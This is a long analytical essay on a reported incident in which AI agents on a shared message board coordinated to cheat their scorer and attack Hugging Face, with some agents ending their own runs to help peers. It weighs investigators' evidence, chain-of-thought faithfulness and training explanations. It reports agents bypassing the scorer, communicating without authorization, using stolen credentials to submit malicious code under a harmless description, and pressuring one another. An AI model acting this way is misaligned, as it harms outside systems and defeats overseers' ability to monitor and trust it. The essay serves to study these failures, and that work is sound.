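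- 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up
- 25 had an assignment from another agent or were doing their part in a division of labor
- 25 wanted to reset the program they had to attack

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned understanding the scorer to around 60% of agents and finding solutions or records to roughly 30%. All other motives, including helping others, made up only about 10%. The investigators think the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart.

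Information about the scorer was useful to every agent on the board, so an agent that wanted it could have been thinking of its own score, everyone's, or both. JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators of the attack, hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its own task. In the same passage, it noted that it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem". Some of the experiments required an agent to give up its own task, but joining the attack did not. The counts are better evidence that agents seldom had to choose between helping themselves and helping the group than that they were mostly out for themselves.

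### Free-riding and trade

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of the kind that would suit an agent that cares only about its own score. Such an agent would read everything on the shared message board, use its budget on its own task and leave the general research to the others. It might even persuade them to work on its problem. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a small fraction stayed focused on those tasks.

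This is a fairly strong sign that the agents were not simply selfish, though it has two weaknesses. The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to themselves, but none of the twelve searches they list was for free-riding, so they were more likely to find helping than free-riding. Also, PHASEONE[big] came close to free-riding early on, when it made a few requests for an honest solution to its own task.

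An agent may also help others because it expects something in return. Explicit trades were rare, but agents could still have hoped to benefit indirectly. In the investigators' paraphrase, one agent considered looking into a problem for another even though this would not directly help with its own task. It reasoned that this might free up other agents' time and that they might then find a generally useful approach. An agent with several days left could reasonably hope to use such an approach itself. Another agent thought its work might help a peer but also wanted to do it for the intellectual value, a motive that is neither selfish in the usual sense nor altruistic.

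The hope of getting help in return cannot explain every case, though. An agent that sends the group a signal after submitting its answer, or passes on its notes at the end of its run, will not be there to receive any help.

### Agents that could already pass

If agents helped only because they had nothing left to lose, an agent that could solve its own task should have submitted its answer and left. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had originally missed that even agents that had solved their tasks were taking part. Cotra answered "Yeah", but then spoke more cautiously. She said that the investigators are not sure of the numbers, that the overwhelming majority of the agents active on the board had impossible tasks, and that "a number of agents" had possible ones. She did not say how many of those had already found a solution when they helped.

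She did describe one agent that, within four hours of the message board's start, solved its task in the intended way and confirmed to the others that its real flag matched the worked-out one. Wijk and colleagues identify the agent as V8SAME.

Even by the group's own beliefs, V8SAME had every reason to expect a pass, because it had an honest flag. It needed nothing from the others. It might have compared the two flags to reassure itself that its own was right, but that would not explain why it told the others the result. Its message helped many agents and was no use to V8SAME. V8SAME also gave up very little to send it, probably no more than a small part of its budget. This is therefore good evidence that an agent would help others for nothing in return, but much weaker evidence that it would have given up its pass for them.

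## How far can the evidence be trusted?

Almost everything known about V8SAME and the other agents comes from one investigation by three people. Wijk and colleagues originally had two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, after their drafts pointed out gaps in the data.

The transcripts had large gaps at first. The investigators started with about 80 that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more before they left. On their second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts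 that it had found with a simple text search for the message board's location. Some of these were already in the earlier batches, so the total came to about 1,300.

The investigators also had a copy of the main message board. It contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, and only about 63,000 were separate messages.

### What is missing from the records

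To find out how complete the larger set was, Wijk and colleagues sampled another 100 messages and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 of them. For six more it found the author, or a likely author, but not the action, and for one it found nobody. (The rows of their table add up to 101, so they seem to have counted one message twice.)

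METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board. One miss in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true gap of up to about 5%, so this conclusion is reasonable but has little margin for error. METR estimates that it could read only a little over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts are incomplete. Some of the missing parts were lost in restarts, which erased an agent's recent record along with its memory.

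Other transcripts seem to stop too early. Three of the 100 messages appeared on the board half an hour, two hours and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended. An automatic program sent the last one, so that agent may already have stopped, but the other two agents had probably kept working.

For the agents that crashed, the end of the transcript does not prove that the run stopped. The other agents' messages are separate evidence that 53927's run stopped. For TGA14565NEW, Wijk and colleagues mention only the transcript.

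The 22-second gap between TGA14565NEW's test and the end of its transcript is also uncertain. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent had checked the time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, and the test provided little evidence of accuracy near the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where estimates could be off by hours. TGA14565NEW's test almost certainly came shortly before its transcript ended, but the exact gap is unreliable.

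The agents' tests on their own records also left false results in some transcripts. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious. They saw no sign that anyone had rewritten a transcript afterwards, but they cannot rule it out. Nothing suggests that an agent invented a sacrifice this way, and a record of helping others to cheat would not have made the agent's own flag look honestly won.

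### How the investigators found the sacrifices

Nobody could read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol run their twelve searches. The search for agents that helped others turned up many of the experiments in which agents put themselves at risk.

Sol listed the entries in each section of a transcript that best fitted the description, explained them, and rated them from 1 to 5 for importance or interest. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked further into some transcripts, and wrote up the most noteworthy cases. The investigators read these write-ups and checked selected passages themselves.

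The search process is a poor way to find out how common these cases are, because a dramatic sacrifice is more likely to get through each step than a dull one. Wijk and colleagues write that "many agents" gave up some of their own chances for their peers, but they give no number. The cases they describe individually involve fewer than twenty of the roughly 1,200 agents. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents considered an experiment that put themselves at risk, how many of those ran one and how many refused. None of the twelve searches looked for refusals. Two other searches, on large joint projects and team structures, might well have turned up recruiters and the agents that refused them, but the investigators had no time to read much of the results.

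The records of some individual cases are also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues added the argument between KAM1196A and ARVO36861B after they had left OpenAI's offices and could no longer open the transcripts. They relied on an AI agent's notes, so the wording of the message and the outcome are both uncertain. They also lost track of which agent had written one of the apologies for a false alarm.

No published case includes both an agent's private reasons for a sacrifice and confirmation that it went through with it. The reasons for giving up a whole task are on record for three agents (KAM1196A, EARLY[big] and the one that accepted "permadeath"), but nobody has confirmed what any of them did next. Some runs did end after an experiment, most clearly 53927's, but the published evidence for that case consists of messages to other agents and includes none of its private reasoning.

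### GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst

Sol had itself taken part in the incident. Its analysis for the investigators was well over a thousand pages long and would have cost about $400,000 if OpenAI had charged for it.

The AI analysis contained mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. An early figure was missing a large amount of data, and one report described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Ryan Greenblatt later described the analysis as "often missing key details, wrong" or hard to understand.

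Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This sympathy may be a worse problem than carelessness. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol did not clearly describe this as deceptive. A second AI agent, which the investigators asked to review the case, suggested that Sol's account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

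The investigators worry that Sol's choice of anecdotes made the agents look better-intentioned, or better coordinated, than they were. An analyst with this bias could easily describe an agent that only did as it was told as one that sacrificed itself. They also could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, although they noticed no case of it.

The agents' own words are better evidence than any description of them. KAM1196A's "gut says don't throw away" is on record, however Sol interpreted it. But Sol influenced which passages the investigators saw, and it could have left out a selfish remark a few lines away.

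### Paraphrases and redactions

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. A statement on the first page says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

The report could include only thirty word-for-word passages of the agents' reasoning. A private version for OpenAI had more than a hundred, and the investigators had to paraphrase many of those they wanted to keep. Both passages in which an agent calls its own help "altruistic" are paraphrases. One of them seems to appear twice in slightly different words, first as "It would be altruistic" and later as "it's altruistic to do it". The agent may have used the word, or the investigators may have chosen it to summarize clumsier wording. The passage "diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool" is better evidence because it is in the agent's own words.

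OpenAI also removed the sizes of the agents' budgets, so readers know that EARLY[big] had a "very large" budget but can't work out how much more it was asked to give up than an agent with a few hours left.

### What can written reasoning show about motive?

An agent's chain of thought is the best available evidence of its motives, but it may not be a full or honest account of why the agent acted. An agent could write what it wants a reader to believe. It could also decide for one reason and write down another without intending to deceive.

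It seems unlikely that the agents wrote their reasoning to make a good impression on the scorer. One of the twelve searches looked for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. The agents apparently did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning, and they openly discussed cheating there, which they would hardly have done if they were trying to make a good impression.

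OpenAI's training may have made its models' written reasoning more reliable as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the model learned to keep cheating without writing the plan down. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so its models should have had less reason to learn to hide their plans.

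Reasons that the agent didn't state are harder to rule out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The models in July were newer and their situation was very different, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to them. But a recruiter's message could similarly change what an agent does without the agent giving it as the reason.

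Written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing on problems they could solve only by working through them in writing. An agent probably needs written reasoning to arrange for a signal to reach the group after it has stopped. But it can say yes to a recruiter without that reasoning, so it could have decided before it wrote anything about fairness or honor.

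The chains of thought are better evidence of what the agents believed than of why they acted. The agents' long effort to get past the second check would make little sense if they had not believed the check was real. It is also believable that an agent expected to be gone when its signal arrived. The evidence is much weaker when KAM1196A attributes its decision to "continuity and fairness", because an agent that was giving in to pressure might have written the same thing.

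Some of this caution gets lost in retellings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a widely read blog's commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) trusts the report by default "for ease of language", then states that agents were "often motivated purely to help peers". The agents' quoted reasoning fits that description in a few cases, but it can't establish that helping peers was their only motive.

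Researchers could learn more by putting the same model in EARLY[big]'s position many times, with and without the message telling it to sacrifice itself, or with and without the belief that it was poisoned, and seeing when it agreed. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment because they had no access to HPIM. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.

### Was the investigation independent?

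Much of the criticism of the investigation was about OpenAI's terms. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, and their agreement with the company limited them to seven questions, including one they added at its request. They were not to study how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI commented on several drafts.

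According to Kahn's summary, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a plane crash investigation in this way. Kahn agrees, and also asks why the investigators had only six days and why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. The investigators gave a similar estimate of the activity missing from their data, which they attributed partly to restarts.

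OpenAI said many of the redactions were meant to protect its intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, does not think such concerns justify restricting access. In the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

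However, no law required OpenAI to give outside researchers access. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that OpenAI did so voluntarily and did not have to publish this much detail. OpenAI also gave more access than it had first agreed to, and without the third visit the investigators would have missed most of the activity.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of Sol. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they were aware a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. But they "stand by" their substantive claims and conclusions. The footnote was in the report from the start, so it is not a reply to Wildeford. Their assurance is about what they included, so it does not really meet his objection to what OpenAI had kept out of the investigation.

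OpenAI's report, published the same day, gives some support to the investigators' account. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns behind the incident. But this is not fully independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work.

The terms probably did little to distort the accounts of individual sacrifices. It is hard to see what OpenAI would gain from having its agents appear to talk one another into crashing, and the most awkward findings stayed in. The terms did more to limit explanations of the agents' behavior. Outsiders can describe what the agents wrote and did, but without access to the model, the sizes of the budgets or any account of the training, they have no direct way to find out what made the agents willing to do it.

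## Can training with shared rewards teach an agent to give up its own?

Several commentators on the August reports have suggested that OpenAI trained the agents in teams and rewarded each one partly for its teammates' results. An agent trained this way might learn to give up its own score when doing so helped the others enough.

Training with shared rewards would explain why an agent might crash itself for the benefit of others. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Agents could easily learn to cheat this way. For example, OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in its environment, copied the original and earned a reward, so training strengthened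 that behavior. It is much harder to see how an agent could learn to crash itself this way, because an agent that never submits an answer scores nothing.

The July runs could not have taught the agents to make sacrifices, because ExploitGym was a test and did not change the models. If the agents learned this behavior, they learned it before those runs.

Training can reinforce an agent's behavior even if that behavior ends its run. The training process scores each run after it ends, then updates the model that later runs will use. If a run that crashed got a high enough reward, later runs would crash more often. The question is whether anything in OpenAI's training could have given such a run a high reward.

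### How a team score changes the choice

A developer can mix an agent's own score with its team's:

R_i = (1 − t) × r_i + t × (the team's average score)

Here r_i is agent i's score on its own task, and R_i is the reward that training uses. The setting t runs from 0, where only the agent's own score counts, to 1, where only the team's average counts.

Suppose five agents each have a hard task and a 10% chance of passing it if they all work alone. The team can expect 0.5 passes. Now suppose one agent becomes a scout. It spends its whole run on an experiment and scores zero, but what it learns raises the other four agents' chances to 30% each. The team can now expect 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 passes, an average of 0.24 per agent.

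If the scout had carried on with its own task, its own chance and the team's average would both have been 0.1, so its expected reward would have been 0.1 at any value of t. As a scout, it earns nothing for itself and gets t × 0.24 from the team's average. Scouting therefore gives a higher expected reward when t is above 0.1 / 0.24, or about 0.42.

| t | Expected reward for carrying on | Expected reward for scouting | What training strengthens |
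|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | Carrying on |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Carrying on |
| 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.14 | Scouting |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | Scouting |

At t = 0.2, a scout would more than double the team's passes, and training would still teach agents not to scout.

An agent with poor prospects needs a much smaller t to give up its own task. If the scout's own task is impossible and the other four still start at 10%, the scout gives up nothing, and any t above zero is enough. The same applies to an agent that has already passed. With t at 0.5, an agent that raises one teammate's chance by 20 percentage points adds 0.5 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.02 to its own reward. This gain is small, but an agent rewarded only for its own score would gain nothing. Even a weak team reward in training could therefore explain why V8SAME, which had already solved its task, told the others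 that its flag matched the worked-out one.

The hypothesis borrows from biology. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how natural selection could favor an animal that reduces its own chances of having offspring. A gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule says that it will spread when

relatedness × benefit to the relatives > cost to the helper,

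with the benefit and the cost both measured in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an animal that dies to save three of them can still leave more copies of the gene than one that saves itself, if all of them would have had equally many offspring. For a single sibling it would not be worth it.

In the scouting example, the scout loses 0.1 passes and the other four agents gain a total of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so scouting would need a relatedness above one eighth. Setting t to about 0.42 in a team of five has the same effect. The formula gives the agent's own score a weight of 1 − t + t/5 and each teammate's score a weight of t/5, so at that setting a teammate's score counts one eighth as much as the agent's own.

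The weight on each teammate shrinks as the team grows. At t = 0.5, an agent in a team of five values a teammate's pass at one sixth of its own, while an agent in a team of 1,200 would value it at about one twelve-hundredth. A sacrifice in the larger team can still increase the agent's reward, but only if it helps very many agents at once.

A developer chooses t and can leave it at zero, whereas animals can't choose how closely they are related.

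### What is known about OpenAI's training

OpenAI has trained game-playing agents with this formula. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, consisted of five copies of one model, each controlling its own character. OpenAI called the setting "team spirit" and kept it low early in training, then raised it later, because a shared score makes it harder to tell which of an agent's own actions were good. In the scouting example, the scout raises the team's average by 0.14, but a single team's average varies by about as much through luck alone. Training would have to compare many teams to detect the difference.

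Also in 2019, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek using only a team score. Every hider got a point if the whole team was out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them, so even a well-hidden agent lost a point when a teammate was visible. In an earlier experiment, in which agents developed a simple language, OpenAI gave each agent the sum of all the agents' rewards.

This history shows that OpenAI knew how to use shared rewards and had found them useful. It is weak evidence about HPIM, a language model that OpenAI trained years later on very different tasks. Characters that die in Dota 2 also come back after a while, so even an agent with full team spirit never learned to give up the rest of its game.

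OpenAI has confirmed that it now trains language models to work together. Its technical report says that a model with the official collaboration tool can launch a small number of other agents, delegate parts of its task to them and exchange information with them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter statement from the same day, says that the company enables these features for only "some fraction of samples". The company intends to keep agents isolated from one another in most training and testing.

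After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for agents that had communicated without the tool. It found rare cases, including some from the training of HPIM. Typically, an agent left a note in a shared system as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent then found the note, realized it was not alone and started using the system to collaborate. Training then reinforced the behavior. In one of the training runs that contributed to HPIM, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, became much more common.

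OpenAI believes that this began with "generalization from multi-agent training", meaning that agents that had learned to collaborate through the collaboration tool started to collaborate without it. This explanation is plausible, and only OpenAI has seen the training. But OpenAI has published no experiment that tests it, such as training the same model without the tool to see whether the notes still appear.

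The explanation also covers only why agents talked to each other, not why one would give up its own run. OpenAI has not published how it scored agents that worked as a team. The technical report says only that this was training "where collaborating with other agents is beneficial". Collaborating could have been beneficial because the agents shared a score, or because an agent that got help solved its own task more often, which would be true even at t = 0. METR's investigation doesn't fill this gap because incidents from training were outside its scope.

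OpenAI's description suggests a lead agent with several helpers working on one task. If so, there may have been only one answer to score, and the helpers had no scores of their own. That differs from the scouting example, where every agent could have passed. A helper trained on the team's result could learn that its own run is expendable, since it loses nothing by crashing as long as the lead agent gets the right answer. But it would never have had to choose between its own pass and another agent's, a choice the agents in July believed they faced.

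The hypothesis has two versions. The stronger version assumes that OpenAI trained agents that each had their own score and rewarded them for giving it up, but there is no public evidence of this. The weaker version assumes only ordinary teamwork with a shared result, which OpenAI may well have used in training. We would still need an explanation for why agents that had learned to be expendable helpers behaved the same way when they had tasks of their own.

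### How helping can spread without a team score

A developer may not need to reward helping at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how reinforcement learning changes traits that the grader ignores. They show that the change follows the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how a trait becomes more or less common from one generation to the next. (Hamilton used it that same year to derive his rule in a more general form.) For a behavior that is visible in the model's output, the equation comes down to

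change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, s).

Here s is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which a training step makes that attempt more or less likely. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If 10% of attempts show a trait and a training step makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely, that share rises to 12%, and the covariance is 0.02.

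Training can reinforce a trait even if the grader doesn't reward it, as long as attempts with the trait tend to score well for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking".

The researchers tested the idea by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had supposedly suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the researchers varied how often the hint was right. They then tested the model with hints that were always wrong. When at least half of the training hints had been right, the model followed almost every wrong one. No one had rewarded it for deferring, but deferring had often led to the right answer. The researchers' equation closely predicted how this habit grew.

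Sharing information with other agents could spread in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the agents in a training run find a message board and that they all both ask and answer questions there. Answering takes time and lowers an agent's own chance of passing from 45% to 40%, while agents that never find the board pass 10% of the time. Because agents on the board pass four times as often as the others, training strengthens what they do, including the answering that lowers their own chance of passing.

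This wouldn't last forever, because agents that began to read the board without answering would pass 45% of the time, and further training should favor them. Yet Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding in July. The training may have stopped too early for free-riding to spread, agents that gave no answers may have received less help, or OpenAI's training may have rewarded answering, as a team score would.

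Hitchhiking is a much better explanation for an agent sharing its notes than for an agent ending its own run. Under individual scoring, an agent that ends its run before submitting anything scores zero, so training should make this sacrifice rarer if other attempts at the same task sometimes pass.

Training with shared rewards would not teach an agent to give up its own task when that task is impossible. Many reinforcement learning methods judge an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. Soubki and colleagues used one in which the model tries each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above average. If eight attempts at a task all score zero, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from them. If one of the eight agents used its attempt to help someone else, training would not favor that choice over the other seven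 agents' work on the task.

The training pressure against sacrifice depends on how much expected score the agent gives up. Sacrificing a task that agents pass 80% of the time lowers the expected score by 0.8. The loss is 0.1 for a task they pass 10% of the time and zero for an impossible one. A model trained on a mix of tasks could therefore learn to work for itself when it has a good chance of passing, but never learn to avoid sacrifice when it is stuck.

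OpenAI's training included some impossible tasks, which the company says it did not intend. On 8 May, for instance, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from Google Drive files that it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks but can't catch all of them in training on this scale.

A habit of sacrifice could survive training on impossible tasks, which would not punish it. But that training would not reward the habit either, so something else would have to create it. In one simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait absent from all of the model's possible actions could not become more common, however strongly they tied it to reward. Likewise, an agent would have to give up its run for others at least occasionally before training could strengthen that behavior.

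The same result suggests a reason why a habit learned in teams might persist. OpenAI means most agents in training to work alone, and an agent that has no contact with others can't sacrifice itself for them. These tasks would therefore put no direct pressure on the habit, even if it would be costly there. Training would shape it mainly on the tasks where agents work together, and those are the tasks where a team score might reward it. (Training on other tasks could still weaken it indirectly, because it changes the same model.)

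### Would the habit carry over to the July test?

OpenAI is not known to have used a team score in the July test, and the agents' reasoning is full of concern about their own flags and passes. If training on a team score had taught them to make sacrifices, they were still making them in a test where doing so no longer brought them a reward.

Training with shared rewards could teach an agent to give up its own, because a model doesn't have to work out in every situation what will earn it a reward. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models by the patterns of computation that influence their actions. Certain situations activate a pattern, and training makes it more or less influential. He quotes the example of a cleaning robot with a pattern that makes it grab trash whenever it sees some, without having to think about its reward. An agent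 might have a pattern of pooling its efforts with other agents when it is stuck and finds them nearby. A team score could have strengthened this pattern in training, and the message board could have activated it in July without any such score. Something similar happened, with a simpler habit, in the small model that kept following wrong hints.

Experiments on whether trained habits carry over have had mixed results. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI study that used reinforcement learning to make a model more truthful and more willing to accept correction, among other things. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 512 attempts in each. It improved in subject areas left out of the training and on general tests of alignment. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not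 good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. They rewarded the traits directly and did not study sacrifice, so their results show only that this kind of carry-over can happen. HPIM could have been more like GPT-OSS-20B or more like the other two.

The variety of the training may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work in many environments over those that work in only a few. *Physics of RL* uses a simpler mathematical model and similarly predicts that sufficiently varied training can make thinking about what earns reward an AI's dominant strategy, even if the AI starts out very unlikely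 to do so.

This seems to count against the hypothesis, even though cooperation is useful on many kinds of task. The strategy both works discuss is seeking reward, and a reward-seeking agent would have behaved differently in July. It would help its team when the team shared a score and look after itself when only its own score counted. The agents believed that the scorer would judge each of them separately, so a pure reward-seeker with any chance of passing should have refused to give up that chance. The more varied OpenAI's training was, the more surprising a real sacrifice becomes, unless the agent had misunderstood what would earn it a reward.

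However, reinforcement learning doesn't always seem to produce reward-seekers. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI had found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in training were more inclined to please their grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on the model and on what its developers trained it to do. Outsiders don't know what HPIM was trained to do.

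The July cases only partly fit the hypothesis. One agent wondered whether a peer's success would improve its own score, and helped without settling the question. A model that had sometimes shared a score with others in training might wonder about this, but so might any agent that did not know how the test worked. The first volunteer that called its diagnostics "not useful to us, but shared pool" also behaved as an agent trained with a team score would.

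Agent 49903 fits this explanation less well because, at least in its written reasoning, it did not count the agents its experiment might help. An agent trained on a team's score should have learned to count them, or at least to act as if it did. On this evidence, 49903 looks more like an agent with t close to zero.

We can learn little about t from most of the other volunteers, because they thought they had almost nothing to lose. Even a very weak team reward in training could have made them willing to volunteer, and so could other influences, such as a general habit of following instructions.

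OpenAI could test the hypothesis much more directly than anyone else. It could publish how it scored its teams, which would settle whether t was ever above zero. It has also used AI to review millions of past training and testing runs, and it could search those for agents that ended their own attempts in order to help others. It could then check what rewards those agents received and whether such cases became more common as training went on. Comparisons with other companies' models, such as those in Anthropic's teams of agents, are less informative because those models differ from HPIM in many other ways.

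Researchers outside OpenAI could run a smaller version of the experiment by training two copies of an open model on the same team tasks, one with t = 0 and the other with t = 0.6. They could then give each agent its own task and score, and offer it the chance to end its run to help the others. If the model trained with t = 0.6 volunteered more often, and was more willing when more agents would benefit, that would be good evidence that shared rewards can teach this kind of sacrifice. If both models volunteered equally often, and mainly when another agent told them to, the team score would probably not be the cause.

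## Could pressure, human writing or being copies explain it instead?

Besides group reward, Or Rubin, the Tel Aviv University sociologist, suggests two other explanations for the agents' sacrifices. According to i24NEWS, one is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with whoever they are talking to. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so an agent may give in to others that keep pressing it, even against its own interests. The other is human writing. Models learn from books, newspapers and research papers full of cooperation, solidarity and self-sacrifice, and they may repeat these patterns when they are in a group.

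Rubin stresses that these are only hypotheses and warns against assuming that the agents feel human emotions or genuine solidarity. Olcott (2026) goes further in *AI for the Common Good?* and suggests that the incident may hold "a lesson about solidarity". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, is more skeptical. In the newspaper De Tijd, she describes Dwarkesh Patel's talk of three successive "AI civilisations" as a clever way to attract attention.

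The agents' own words can't show whether they felt anything. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it learned that phrase from people and could have used it with or without a feeling behind it. We can still ask what led the agents to their decisions. Besides Rubin's hypotheses, commentators have suggested that the agents took each other's messages as orders, or that they cooperated because nearly all of them were copies of one model.

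### Did the agents give in to pressure?

Sycophancy probably starts with training on human preferences. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. They often prefer to hear that they are right. Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that sycophancy is pervasive in AI responses. Users like it and it increases engagement, so there has been little incentive to reduce it.

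That research is about models talking to people, but models can be too agreeable with each other as well. In *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, Carrigan quotes an example from the AI Village, a project in which several AI models work on goals together. While the models were organizing an event, OpenAI's o3 imagined that they had a list of 93 contacts. The others went along with this, and the group wasted more than eight hours.

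*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on how groups of models reach agreement. Each model tends to adopt the most popular opinion around it, which helps large groups coordinate. Follow-up studies suggest that this can also lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly justified carrying on by saying that its peers were doing it.

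Agreeing that a contact list exists is much easier than ending one's own run. The best evidence that pressure could also make an agent end its run is EARLY[big], which objected, received an order with no argument, and then found a reason to obey. According to i24NEWS, other agents "repeatedly encouraged" the agent in its example, which seems to be EARLY[big]. Wijk and colleagues say only that other agents convinced it, and they quote a single message.

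KAM1196A may have faced more sustained pressure, since ARVO36861B held it to a promise it had already tried to put off. But ARVO36861B also gave reasons, and an agent that believed them and wanted to help could have agreed without being sycophantic.

Repeated requests can also work on an agent that never becomes more agreeable. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of saying yes each time another agent asks it to end its run. After ten requests, the chance that it has agreed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One yes is enough, because the agent can reverse a refusal at any time but can't restart its run after agreeing. Sycophancy would add to this effect if each request made the next one harder to refuse.

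However, sycophancy can't explain the agents that volunteered without anyone pressing them, including the one that added its diagnostics for the "shared pool". It also doesn't explain why the agents deferred to each other rather than to OpenAI, whose instructions told them to use only the assigned flaw. We might expect a model trained to please people to side with OpenAI. Perhaps the other agents had more influence because they kept writing, while OpenAI had given its instructions only once, at the start.

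The agents also contradicted each other at times. When OUR057A predicted a wave of restarts on very little evidence and asked others to prepare for it, they quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. Another agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group for "CONSENT_or_VETO". A group of purely agreeable agents would have let the email go out, but an agent called 38148C vetoed it because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access to something.

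The agent that had asked for consent accepted the veto immediately, writing, "Clear VETO, do not email. Good." It may have been agreeable, found the objection convincing, or treated the veto as an order.

### Did the agents take messages as orders?

Wijk and colleagues noted that the agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, which would require neither repeated pressure nor a wish to please. Developers train models to follow instructions, and try to teach them to obey their developer and user but treat commands found in a web page or file as information. Models sometimes get this wrong, and attackers exploit the mistake by planting commands where a model will read them, a trick known as prompt injection. The message board may have had the same effect without anyone intending it.

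Some people who responded online to the group-reward hypothesis have proposed a more specific version of it. Suppose that in training, a lead agent divides a hard problem among several helpers, and each helper earns a reward if the lead agent gets the right answer. A helper could work out how its part fits into the whole, but this takes effort, and the lead agent has already done it. The helper will usually do just as well by following its instructions. Training might therefore teach it to follow whatever instructions it finds in its surroundings. If it later finds a message board where other agents leave instructions, it may follow those too, even one that tells it to end its run.

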